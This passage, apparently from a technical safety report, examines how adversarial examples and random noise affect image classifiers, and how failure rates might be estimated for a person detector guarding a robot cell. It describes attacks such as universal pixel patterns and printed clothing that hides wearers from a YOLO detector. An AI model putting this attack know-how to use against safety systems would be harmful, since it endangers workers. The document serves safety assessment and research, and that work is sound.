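The square root in this formula goes back to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). They asked how long random noise can be before it changes a classifier's answer on more than a small share of noisy copies. For a flat boundary and a share of 1 per cent, they proved that this length is at least √n/3.3 times the distance to the boundary, which is at least 15 times for an input with 2,500 values.

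One of their examples shows how such a weakness can go undetected. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall, and those with horizontal lines slightly darker. A linear classifier cannot recognise the direction of a line, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. They also give a classifier for four-pixel images that does respond to the line's direction, and it makes no mistakes either. Testing on ordinary images therefore cannot distinguish the two, even though a barely visible darkening fools the first classifier and only a change to the line itself fools the second.

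They then measured both lengths on real images, using support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The table divides the length of noise that changed 1 per cent of answers by the length of the crafted change. (The published lengths have only one to three significant figures, so the ratios are rough.)

| Classifier | Handwritten digits, 784 values | Aeroplanes and cars, 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
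| Linear (flat boundary) | 12 | 24 |
| Quadratic | 11 | 24 |
| Cubic | 10 | 22 |
| Half-space prediction | 12 | 24 |

The linear classifier has to agree with the prediction, apart from errors of measurement. The other two have curved boundaries and still come close.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the proof to boundaries that curve only slightly, and found that its estimates fitted the neural networks of the time well. Slight curvature matters because noise moves an image far parallel to the boundary. Suppose the nearest error is 0.23 from the image, σ is 0.1 and a typical noisy copy is 5.5 away. If the boundary curves around the image like a sphere of radius 150, it is about 0.1 closer at that distance, and the error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If it curves away by the same amount, the rate falls to about 0.04 per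 cent.

The same paper covers searches that are only partly random. A tester picks m random directions and looks for the shortest change that combines only those directions and causes an error. That change is about √(n/m) times as long as the distance to the nearest error. With n = 3,072 values and m = 31 directions, it is about 10 times as long. Purely random noise of that length would cause one error in 67 million copies. So even a search limited to 1 per cent of the directions finds errors that random sampling would almost never find.

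Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that untrained image networks with random weights have errors within a distance of an input that is about 1/√d times the input's length. But d is the number of values at each position in the image, and a colour camera records only three, so the theorem is almost uninformative for ordinary photographs.

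### Accurate and vulnerable at the same time

Theorem 1 concerns a single image near a boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that a whole class of images can lie near one, using a model in which each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1. The balls overlap almost completely, and the classifier divides them with a flat boundary halfway between their centres.

Suppose the centres are 0.2 apart and the space has 3,072 dimensions. Even with the centres this close, the classifier gets at most one point in ten million wrong, because nearly all the volume of such a ball lies very close to a flat slice through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore about 0.1 from the boundary. A crafted change of length 0.2 fools the classifier on all but one point in ten million, whereas a random change of up to the same length causes an error with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁵.

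The robot cell's target also allows an error rate of one in ten million per approach. In this model, a classifier could therefore meet that target even though an attacker could fool it on almost any input. Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres example has the same property, but its data lie on thin shells. Sutton and colleagues also prove more general versions of the result for other distributions and curved boundaries.

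Another of their theorems concerns changes that work on many inputs. Take two random points from the same class, and consider all the changes that push the first point past the boundary by more than γ. If the points fill the ball evenly, the probability that every one of these changes also fools the classifier on the second point is at least

(1 − (1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²

With 3,072 values, this is 38 per cent for γ = 0.05 and 96 per cent for γ = 0.1. With 150,528 values, it is practically 100 per cent for both. All the points are almost equally far from the same boundary, so a change that moves one of them well past it will move nearly all the others past it too.

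If the detector in the robot cell behaved like this, someone with access to the image data could add one fixed pattern to every frame and hide most workers, without computing a new change for each person. Other researchers had already found such universal patterns for real networks. The theorem assumes that the whole class faces a single flat boundary, and the guarantee weakens as the boundary bends. It also doesn't make the pattern any easier to hit by chance, since random noise is still very unlikely to point in that direction. (Whether a pattern made for one network fools a different one is a separate problem, which affects redundant channels.)

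### Two thousand random changes per image

Sutton and colleagues tested real networks on several image datasets. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and trained a network for each. For every image that a network classified correctly, they calculated the direction of change that increased the network's error fastest and tried changes of 256 lengths in that direction, up to 5. If any of these changes made the network misclassify the image, they counted the image as susceptible and recorded the shortest length that worked. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each susceptible image, at several multiples of that length.

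The table gives the results on test images. The figures for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs are medians over several two-class tasks. The ImageNet figures are for two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, which choose among 1,000 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Susceptible to attack | 89.96% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
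| Of these, failed on any draw at 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.36% | virtually none | virtually none |
| At 5 times | 2.57% | 5.1% | virtually none | virtually none |
| At 10 times | 40.57% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

In the last three rows, an image counts as failed if even one of its 2,000 random changes fooled the network, so the error rate per change is much lower than the figures shown. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 changes at 10 times the attack's length caused an error, or 4.15 per cent. For a picture of an aeroplane, only four did, or 0.2 per cent.

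If none of the 2,000 changes to an image caused an error, the test shows only that the image's error rate is below about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is about 15,000 times 10⁻⁷.

The results also varied by task. Random changes 10 times as long as the attack fooled the network on 4.7 per cent of susceptible images in the task of distinguishing deer from horses, and on 59 per cent in the task of distinguishing dogs from trucks.

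In a two-class task, every error is a switch to the other class. An attacker of the robot cell needs the network to make one particular error, reporting that nobody is there. Needing a specific error may not make the attack much harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a network to give a chosen wrong answer took only a slightly larger change to the image than forcing any wrong answer, and that the difference shrank as image resolution rose.

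### More errors than a flat boundary predicts

The experiments support the general claim, since random changes mostly failed where crafted ones succeeded. But random changes caused errors far more often than the half-space model predicts. At 10 times the distance to the nearest error, the model gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ errors per draw for CIFAR-10, so 2,000 draws should find an error for about three images in 100,000. In the experiment, they found one for 41 per cent of susceptible images. At 5 times the distance, the model predicts practically no failures, but the experiment found 2.57 per cent.

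One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. It searched along a single straight line from each image, so it could easily have missed a closer error in another direction. Sutton and colleagues describe the recorded length as an upper bound. In their tests, a few random changes no longer than the attack still fooled the network, on up to 0.26 per cent of susceptible test images for CIFAR-10 tasks and 1.84 per cent for one pair of traffic signs. This would be impossible if the attack had always found the nearest error.

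The overestimate need not be large. The attack on the cat had a length of 1.94. Under the half-space model, an error rate of 4.15 per cent puts the nearest error at 0.61, about a third as far away. For the aeroplane, the attack's length was 0.39 and the error rate implies 0.20. A better search might well find errors at these distances. On one CIFAR-10 image, a stronger attack used by Ford and colleagues found an error at 0.159, while the half-space model predicted 0.081.

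The other obvious explanation is curvature, because a boundary that bends around the image causes more random errors than a flat one at the same distance. Several flat boundaries at that distance would also raise the error rate, but it would take nearly three million of them to explain the cat image's rate. The published figures do not separate the effect of curvature from that of a weak attack.

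The discrepancy shows that using an attack to estimate an error rate can mislead a safety engineer. If the attack overestimates the distance by a factor of three, the formula can give an error rate of 10⁻⁸ when the true rate in noise is 4 per cent.

### Images with no margin

Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which random noise does reveal the weakness. They cut a ball in half and assigned each half to a different class, leaving no gap between the two flat faces. The classifier separates the classes exactly at the cut and makes no mistakes on clean data.

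When the number of dimensions, n, is large, most points in each half of the ball lie within a distance of around 1/√n from the cut. A random change moves a point toward or away from the cut by a distance that also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Because both distances shrink at the same rate, the chance of an error does not fall as n grows. If random changes are a tenth as long as the ball's radius, about 3 per cent of them cause an error regardless of n, so a tester would find an error within a few dozen attempts.

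Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss adversarial weakness because of the margin between typical images and the boundary. If the margin stays the same as the dimension grows, the chance of a random error falls exponentially. The comparison also suggests that a noise test of the robot cell would probably expose the weakness in a case where the network only just detects a worker, such as one in dark clothes against a dark floor. The test would reveal nothing about an image with a moderate margin, even if an attacker could fool the network with an invisible change to that image.

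### Noise per pixel and noise in total

Both groups' results follow from the same formula. Ford and colleagues chose noise strong enough to cause errors in 1 per cent of copies. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length of this noise is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues went up to only 10 times that distance, where the formula predicts an error rate of about 10⁻⁸, so they should see hardly any errors.

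Sutton and colleagues write that random errors become exponentially rare as the dimension grows, but they keep the total length of the noise fixed. They caution that their limits behave differently if the change to each value is capped instead of the change to the whole image. In a camera, every pixel adds its own noise, so an image with four times as many pixels has noise that is twice as long in total. In the half-space model, the error rate depends only on the noise per pixel and the distance to the nearest error, not on the number of pixels. Higher resolution therefore does not automatically make it harder for a camera's own noise to trigger a nearby error.

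Random testing can therefore reveal adversarial weakness if the noise is strong enough, but strengthening the noise helps more than adding samples. If 2,000 noisy copies of an image produce no error, the half-space model implies that the nearest error is at least about 3σ away. Ten million copies without an error raise this to only 5σ, whereas doubling σ and passing the same 2,000-copy test doubles the distance. But stronger noise also moves the copies farther from the original image, and the boundary is less likely to be flat over that larger range.

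Training on noise moved the nearest errors farther from the input images in Ford and colleagues' experiments, but in Sutton and colleagues' experiments it reduced accuracy and had little effect on susceptibility to attack. When the task was telling aeroplanes from cars, the strongest noise, which could change a pixel by its full range, lowered test accuracy from 96 to 84 per cent. The share of images open to attack fell from 87 to 74 per cent, and the average size of a successful perturbation was unchanged.

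Part of the difference may come from how they measured susceptibility. They counted an image as susceptible if any change of length up to 5 fooled the network, which is more than 20 times the 0.23 in Ford and colleagues' example. A network could become considerably harder to fool with small changes while its images still counted as susceptible. The average attack length is more sensitive, but it did not consistently improve either. In this task, training with weak noise shortened it from 1.25 to 0.69. The benefit of noise training seems to depend on the network and the strength of the noise.

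The two groups also ask different questions. Ford and colleagues ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close, given how often a network fails in noise, and conclude that they are not. Sutton and colleagues ask whether someone who sees few or no failures in noise can assume that no crafted change will work, and conclude that this assumption is unjustified. The half-space formula supports both conclusions.

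### Hidden errors and rare errors

Random tests fail to find the error because random changes almost never produce it. If the machine meets only the same kind of random change in operation, the error will almost never occur there either, so somebody estimating PFH can take the test result as a sign that the error is rare. The weakness still matters to somebody defending the robot cell against sabotage, because an attacker who calculates the right direction of change will find an error that the test team missed.

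For example, the half-space model gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ errors per copy at 10 times the distance. This would be below the permitted 10⁻⁷ per approach even if the network had only one frame to detect the worker.

The reassuring interpretation holds only if the test uses the same kinds of change that the machine will encounter, and Gaussian noise is a poor model of most of them. Sutton and colleagues note that random noise is very unlikely to stop an adversarial example from working, although other researchers had found that ordinary changes in a real scene can. If a crafted change takes an image 0.05 past a flat boundary, camera noise of σ = 0.01 moves it back across in only about three frames in ten million. Noise that varies from frame to frame would therefore not restore detection of the worker, but a step to one side might.

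Ordinary changes can also cause errors that noise tests would not reveal, even without an attacker. In Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard's example of vertical and horizontal lines, suppose the images have 50 by 50 pixels and the linear classifier relies on a brightness difference of 0.002 from the midpoint, about half a brightness level out of 256. Noise of σ = 0.01 changes a typical pixel by several times that amount, but the changes mostly cancel when the classifier adds them up. The probability of an error is about 10⁻²³, so no practical noise test would find one. But if a dimming lamp darkens every pixel by slightly more than half a level, the classifier misclassifies every image with a vertical line.

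## Measures between average error and worst case

The robot cell's network can therefore perform well in random noise but badly under attack. Researchers have proposed measures that put both results on one scale, and some have tried to calculate a failure rate from these measures.

### Two definitions of robustness

Both definitions start with an image x, its correct answer y and a set of allowed changes, such as all changes that shift no pixel value by more than γ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, write worst-case robustness as a score of 1 or 0:

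AR(x) = 1 if h(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ, and 0 otherwise

Here h(x + δ) is the network's answer for the changed image. Probabilistic robustness also needs a distribution ω, which gives each allowed change a probability:

PR(x) = P[h(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from ω

Ford and colleagues measured the error rate in noise, μ, which equals 1 − PR(x) when ω is Gaussian. Averaging either score over many images gives a score for the whole network.

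Rice and colleagues proposed a continuous scale between the two in 2021. They start from a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and calculate

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q)

where E is the average over random changes and q is at least 1. At q = 1, this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst one counts.

Robey and colleagues published a different compromise in 2022. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also covers it. An image passes if the network errs on no more than a tolerated share ρ of random changes to it. To train networks for this, they minimise the average loss over the worst changes, for example the worst 1 per cent. Finance uses the same quantity, called conditional value at risk, to estimate the average loss on the worst days.

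### One small error set on each scale

Suppose the network misses a worker under one in a million random changes to an image, so the miss rate μ is 10⁻⁶. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, Rice and colleagues' formula becomes μ^(1/q). The average loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes becomes μ/ρ, or 1 if ρ is smaller than μ. The table gives the image's score on each scale, from 0 for no failure to 1 for certain failure.

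| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over random changes (q = 1) | 10⁻⁶ |
| q = 2 | 10⁻³ |
| q = 6 | 0.1 |
| q = 60 | 0.79 |
| Average over the worst 1 per cent of changes | 10⁻⁴ |
| Average over the worst millionth of changes | 1 |
| Pass or fail, tolerating errors on 1 per cent of changes | 0 (pass) |
| Worst case | 1 |

The error set is the same in every row. For a single image, μ determines all the intermediate scores, so they add no information about how often the network fails.

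The choice of measure matters more when comparing whole networks. Suppose network A errs on 1 per cent of changes to one image in 1,000 and never on the others, while network B errs on one change in 100,000 to every image. Both have an average failure probability of 10⁻⁵. A does better in the worst case, because an attacker can fool it on only 0.1 per cent of images but can fool B on all of them. If the measure tolerates errors on up to 0.1 per cent of the changes to each image, B does better, because it passes on every image while A still fails on one in 1,000. If detection in each approach depends on one image and the random changes match those in operation, both networks would have the same dangerous-failure rate.

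Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the tolerance ρ is another number that someone has to justify. The objection is fair for the robot cell, because the permitted 10⁻⁷ misses per approach is an average over all approaches, and no standard divides it into a tolerance for each image.

By a standard result in probability, the average over the worst changes is also the highest failure probability under any distribution that makes no change more than 1/ρ times as likely as it was in the test. This second meaning is more useful to an engineer. In the example, even if some changes were 100 times as common in the hall as in the test, the network would miss the worker in at most one noisy copy in 10,000. But that limit does not cover changes outside the test distribution, such as the worker kneeling down.

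### Estimating very small probabilities

Nobody can calculate worst-case robustness directly for a large network. Mu and Lim note that even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. Finding an error with an attack proves that the network is not robust at that image, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the share that are robust. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two is often large.

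Plain random sampling works for probabilistic robustness, and its confidence limits hold whatever the shape of the error set. As with approaches, showing that the error probability for one image is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million randomly changed copies without an error. Checking 10,000 images against that tolerance would take 3 × 10¹¹ runs of the network. Checking only the average over images takes about 30 million runs in total, because the tester can draw a new image and a new change each time.

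In 2019, Webb and colleagues reduced this effort for individual images with multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951. It replaces the estimate of one very small probability with estimates of several larger ones. The tester needs to know how close each copy of the image came to an error, and can calculate this margin from the network's internal scores. The margin is the highest score for any wrong answer minus the score for the right one, so it is negative while the network is right and reaches zero at an error.

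The tester might start with 1,000 random copies and keep the 100 with the highest margins. The lowest margin among these becomes the first level, which about one in ten random copies reaches. The tester then generates 1,000 new copies by taking small random steps from the 100, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The best 100 of these set the second level. If errors begin at the seventh level, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷.

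Under ideal conditions, this estimate has a random error of about 25 per cent. At 100 steps for each new copy, it takes about 600,000 runs of the network, while plain sampling would need about 160 million for the same precision. But the walk moves toward higher margins, so it can miss a separate pocket of errors surrounded by low margins. Splitting therefore does not guarantee an upper limit on the failure probability. Later methods also use the network's gradients to find errors faster.

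Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a bound that needs only an average. They express it in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but it follows from a simple argument. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the network errs, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Errors can't be frequent if the average loss is small, and

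P(error) ≤ average loss / 0.69

This bound is too loose to demonstrate a safety target. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 99.99 per cent on every noisy copy would never make an error, but the bound would show only that it errs on fewer than 1.5 copies in 10,000. The bound can show an error probability below 10⁻⁷ only if the average loss is below 7 × 10⁻⁸. The paper uses the bound as a training objective instead.

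### Whether adversarial training also helps in random noise

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst case, so it does not necessarily improve average performance. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 229 networks, 13 training methods and seven image datasets. They found that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness too, and by more than most methods designed to improve it.

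The table gives results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount up to 0.03 or 0.1, which is about 8 or 26 brightness levels. PRBench counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the last two columns combine those scores with clean accuracy to estimate the share of all images it gets wrong. (They ignore any mistakes that noise happens to correct.)

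| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stays correct, noise to 0.03 | Stays correct, noise to 0.1 | All errors, noise to 0.03 | All errors, noise to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 7.4% | 41.5% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 6.7% | 22.5% |
| Worst share of random changes | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 11.3% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
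| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 13.9% | 16.2% |

AT-PR is adversarial training adapted for probabilistic robustness. It trains the network on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it, to remove as much of the error set as possible. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for the usual adversarial training and 3 for ordinary training.

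The adversarially trained network scores better than the ordinary one on PRBench at both noise strengths, and also when the noise follows a Gaussian or Laplace distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as free and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the adversarially trained network misclassifies 16 per cent of clean images, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary network. When those errors are included, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network in weak noise and does better overall only in strong noise.

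In the robot cell, a person the network misses in a clean image is in as much danger as a person it misses in a noisy one. Zhang and colleagues leave images that the network gets wrong even when clean out of PRBench's scores, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. They found that the code for Robey and colleagues' method had included these images when calculating robustness, and corrected this in their own tests. A safety engineer should include them, but count each one as a failure.

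The three kinds of noise in PRBench are also similar, because each changes pixels independently. In earlier tests with fog and low contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy sharply. The benchmark therefore supports a claim about pixel noise, but not about every disturbance that might occur in a factory.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* shows that the two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions. Standard adversarial training concentrates on the strongest adversarial examples, whereas the new method generates examples by a partly random search and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 32.5 per cent of images under a projected gradient descent attack, compared with 51.3 per cent for MART, the best of the older methods under that attack. But at the largest random disturbance tested, its probabilistic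 robustness was 80.6 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for MART and 77.0 per cent for standard adversarial training.

The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Compared with standard adversarial training, the new method raised a larger network's probabilistic robustness from 59.0 to 67.1 per cent but lowered its accuracy under attack from 24.0 to 17.3 per cent. An engineer who compared these two networks by their accuracy under attack would therefore choose the one that fails more often in random noise.

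None of these networks is close to a safety target. Even the best score in the table, 99.7 per cent, means about three errors per 1,000 noisy copies of images that the network gets right without noise.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends on the noise distribution ω, and most researchers choose Gaussian or uniform noise. Wang and colleagues object that an assessor rarely knows the real distribution. They propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness, which is the lowest robustness under any distribution in a set of possible ones.

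This value provably always lies between worst-case and ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set includes every possible distribution, the value equals worst-case robustness, because one of the distributions produces the same adversarial example every time. The assessor's choice of allowed distributions therefore determines where the result falls between the two.

A bad distribution is found by training a small model to generate random changes that cause as many errors as possible. The model combines several Gaussian distributions, whose parameters can be the same for all images or depend on the image, its correct label or both. The table gives the resulting failure probabilities for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly when they are unchanged.

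| Source of the change | Up to 4 brightness levels | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Learned, same for all images | 2.5% | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 4.4% | 13.5% | 35.1% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 1.3% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Learned, depends on both | 3.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| Projected gradient descent attack | 65.1% | 93.7% | 99.95% |

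With changes of up to 16 levels, uniform noise caused errors in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, while changes drawn from a learned distribution caused them in 35 per cent. Someone who tested only with uniform noise could therefore underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 13, even with no attacker involved.

The table shows that the estimate Wang and colleagues call conservative can be too low. Distributions that may depend on both the image and the label include all those that depend only on the label. The worst failure probability among them must therefore be at least the 35.1 per cent found for label-only distributions, yet the search found only 23.7 per cent. Like an attack, the search can show that a network fails at least this often under some distribution, but it cannot rule out a worse one.

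For the robot cell, the method would be most useful if the manufacturer could limit the set using evidence such as measurements of the camera's noise at different temperatures and light levels. Otherwise, the result could describe noise that no camera produces.

### Weighting local errors by how often they matter

A noise test measures errors around individual images, while a failure rate also depends on how often each kind of image occurs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues combine local error measurements with these frequencies to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input in operation. Their method extends one by Zhao and colleagues that expressed the error probability as a sum over inputs.

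Testers divide the space of possible images into small cells. They assume that images with different correct answers are at least some minimum distance apart, so all images in a small enough cell have the same correct answer. This lets a tester label one image and automatically check thousands of variations in the same cell.

They next estimate the probability that an operational input falls in each cell, using data from the machine's intended use. Within each cell, they estimate the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, by plain sampling or a method for rare errors. Finally, they multiply the two figures for each cell and add the results:

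P(error) = Σ pᵢ λᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error probability within that cell. For a safety function, the sum would include only dangerous errors.

Suppose the robot cell's manufacturer sorts its cells into three groups, each containing images of people in the zone.

| Images in the group | Share of inputs | Error probability within the group | Contribution |
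|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 98% | 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Carrying a large box | 1.99% | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kneeling | 0.01% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 100% | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the system relied on a single image each time a person approached, the network would miss ten times as many people as PL d permits, and almost all of them would be kneeling. Making the network more robust to perturbations of images of standing workers would hardly change the number of people missed.

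If an adversarial example is an isolated point in a cell where the network is otherwise right, it adds practically nothing to λᵢ. If it belongs to a larger region of errors, random sampling in the cell can find that region and include it in the sum. Dong and colleagues argue that proving the absence of errors is neither necessary nor realistic, because every practical application accepts some risk.

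The total depends heavily on the estimated shares, and would nearly double if kneeling workers were twice as common as in the table. Someone who recorded 10,000 approaches would expect to see only one kneeling worker, and would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Omitting a group is worse, because the total then excludes its errors.

The method also requires errors within a cell to occur as often in operation as in the test. Sampling all variations equally is convenient, but a real camera may produce some far more often than others. Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the noise distribution. The method also applies only to a network that has finished training.

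Large images have too many cells to test exhaustively. Even for a CIFAR-10 image, dividing the range of each value in half gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells, so testers have to sample the cells as well. If they draw cells at random from the operating distribution, they need very many to find a rare dangerous one, just as in an ordinary test. Checking variations around each image tells them more about that image but does not reveal postures missing from their data.

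Dong and colleagues tried their approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases. They also link it to the safety of the whole machine by using a systematic hazard study and fault trees to work out how reliable the network must be. This makes it the closest of these methods to a PFH calculation, although its result is still a probability per input.

### A failure rate measured under attack

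Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, attack the network and treat its failure rate under attack as an upper bound on its failure rate in use, rather than estimating how often ordinary inputs cause errors.

They argue that dust, lens flare, poor light or a failing sensor could by chance have the same effect on an image as an attack. Since an attack searches for the most harmful disturbance, the real failure rate should not exceed the rate under attack. They add that an attack takes seconds, so developers could run one after every software change, whereas a test large enough to demonstrate a safety target can require ten million to a trillion images and is impossible to repeat that often.

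The study tested a simple network on handwritten digits and a version of ResNet on CIFAR-10, with eight attacks and a range of defences. Each attack used 100 images. No defence worked against every attack, and those that helped against some usually reduced accuracy on clean images. The study puts the true failure rate between a lower estimate from clean images, about 10⁻⁴ per second, and an upper estimate from attacks, about 0.1 per second for the digits and 100 per second for CIFAR-10. It concludes that no tested version of ResNet meets any reasonable definition of safety-critical.

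Part of their reasoning is sound. If every real disturbance stays within the attacker's limits, and the attack finds every error within those limits, then the attack fools the network on at least as large a share of images as random disturbances do. Wang and colleagues prove the same inequality.

The second condition does not hold in practice. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not optimal and can underestimate the worst case, so the measured rate is not strictly an upper bound. The first condition fails when a worker kneels, because kneeling changes the image far more than the attacks do.

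Even a valid upper bound could show only that a network meets the PFH limit. A bound above the limit would not show that the network fails to meet it, because the true rate could still be below the limit. In Wang and colleagues' tests with changes of up to 16 levels, the attack caused errors on 99.95 per cent of images and uniform noise on 2.7 per cent, so the bound can be far above the true rate. Yet Meyers and colleagues propose rejecting any model that does not consistently meet the limit under attack.

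However, the negative conclusion Meyers and colleagues reach about the tested networks does not depend on the attacks. They report 99.83 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A person detector with the same error rate, deciding each approach from one image, would miss someone about 0.017 times per hour at ten approaches an hour, which is 170 times the limit for PL a. They also note that the gap between their two estimates hardly matters when both are far above the limits.

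The units are a more serious problem. PFH counts hours of machine operation, but Meyers and colleagues divide the number of errors by the time the computer takes to classify the images. A processor ten times as fast would then have ten times the failure rate, even though the same number of people walk up to the robot arm and the network misses the same ones. Meyers and colleagues accept this because the network makes more errors in the same time on faster hardware.

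*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 paper, defines the failure rate under attack as the number of errors divided by the time needed to create the adversarial examples. If an attack fools the network on all 100 images in ten seconds, the rate is ten failures per second, but a slower attack that takes 1,000 seconds to do the same gives a rate of only 0.1. The rate helps compare the resources needed to attack a network with those needed to train or defend it, which is one of the aims of the thesis, but it does not measure how often a machine will fail.

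The two works also give different limits. The 2023 paper converts the SIL bands for continuous operation to failures per second roughly correctly. But for functions that act on demand, it lists 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, which is the standard's hourly band for continuous operation. The thesis gives the same numbers as failures per year, which would make the limits 8,760 times as strict as the hourly ones. The paper also describes SIL 1 and SIL 2 as generally unacceptable for safety-critical systems, but SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, the level the robot cell needs.

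An attack is a quick way to compare two versions of a network and can reveal a loss of worst-case robustness, but it can miss improved performance under ordinary noise. In PRBench, training with random noise reduced the error rate under strong noise from 41.5 to 22.5 per cent, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero.

To compare a result under attack with a PFH limit, an engineer has to include how often the relevant inputs occur:

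PFH contribution = D × [a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀]

where D is the number of approaches per hour, a is the share in which the network receives a crafted or equally harmful input, and m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of a miss with and without such an input. An attack that always works shows that m₁ is 1, but it does not reveal a. At ten approaches an hour, the robot cell could then tolerate at most one such input in ten million approaches, or about one every 114 years, even if the network never missed anyone else.

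## How often a crafted input would occur in operation

If a network misses everyone who wears a certain printed shirt, the robot cell's failure rate stays the same until someone walks in wearing one. For crafted inputs alone, the earlier formula for the PFH contribution reduces to

dangerous failures per hour = r × m

where r is the number of approaches per hour in which the camera sees such a pattern, and m is the chance that the network then misses the person in every frame that leaves time to stop the arm.

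Suppose a patch hides its wearer in half of all approaches, so that m is 0.5. To stay within the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, r must then be below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is one approach by a wearer in 500,000 hours, or about 57 years of continuous running, and it leaves no allowance for any other kind of failure. A patch that worked in only 10 per cent of approaches would reach the same limit with one approach about every 11 years.

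People also wear a shirt for more than one approach. If 40 workers share the cell's 87,600 approaches a year, each makes about ten in a working day. A worker who wore the shirt for one day would cause about five dangerous failures, as many as PL d allows in 570 years.

### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

The maker of a patch uses a computer to search for a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence score for the person wearing it. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the maker likes, unlike a crafted change to the pixels, but it has to keep working as the wearer turns, moves and changes size in the image.

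In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested clothing with such a pattern over most of the body. They filmed people with a surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, and ran the videos through YOLO-v5n, a small, fast detector from 2020. The detector found people in plain clothes in every frame. The table shows how often it found people in the patterned clothes, and the last column applies those rates to the robot cell's five usable frames.

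| Movement | Frames in which the detector found the wearer | Chance of five misses in a row, if frames are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9% | 63% |
| Turning round | 18% | 38% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% | 18% |
| Walking | 36% | 11% |
| Running | 16% | 42% |
| Sneaking | 8% | 68% |

Walking matters most for the robot cell, but the pattern worked least well on walking wearers, probably because moving arms and legs cover parts of the print. If misses in the five frames were independent, the network would miss a walking wearer in all five frames in 11 per cent of approaches. If the controller needed two detections to stop the arm, it would fail to stop it in 42 per cent of approaches. Misses tend to persist when their cause does, and if they lasted the whole approach, the failure rate would be 64 per cent.

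These figures may slightly overstate failures of a safety function, because Huang and colleagues counted a detection as a failure if the box around the person was badly placed. Such a detection could still stop the arm.

The pattern hid people in about 90 per cent of computer-rendered images, but in only 75 per cent of photographs of the real printed clothes (392 of 525).

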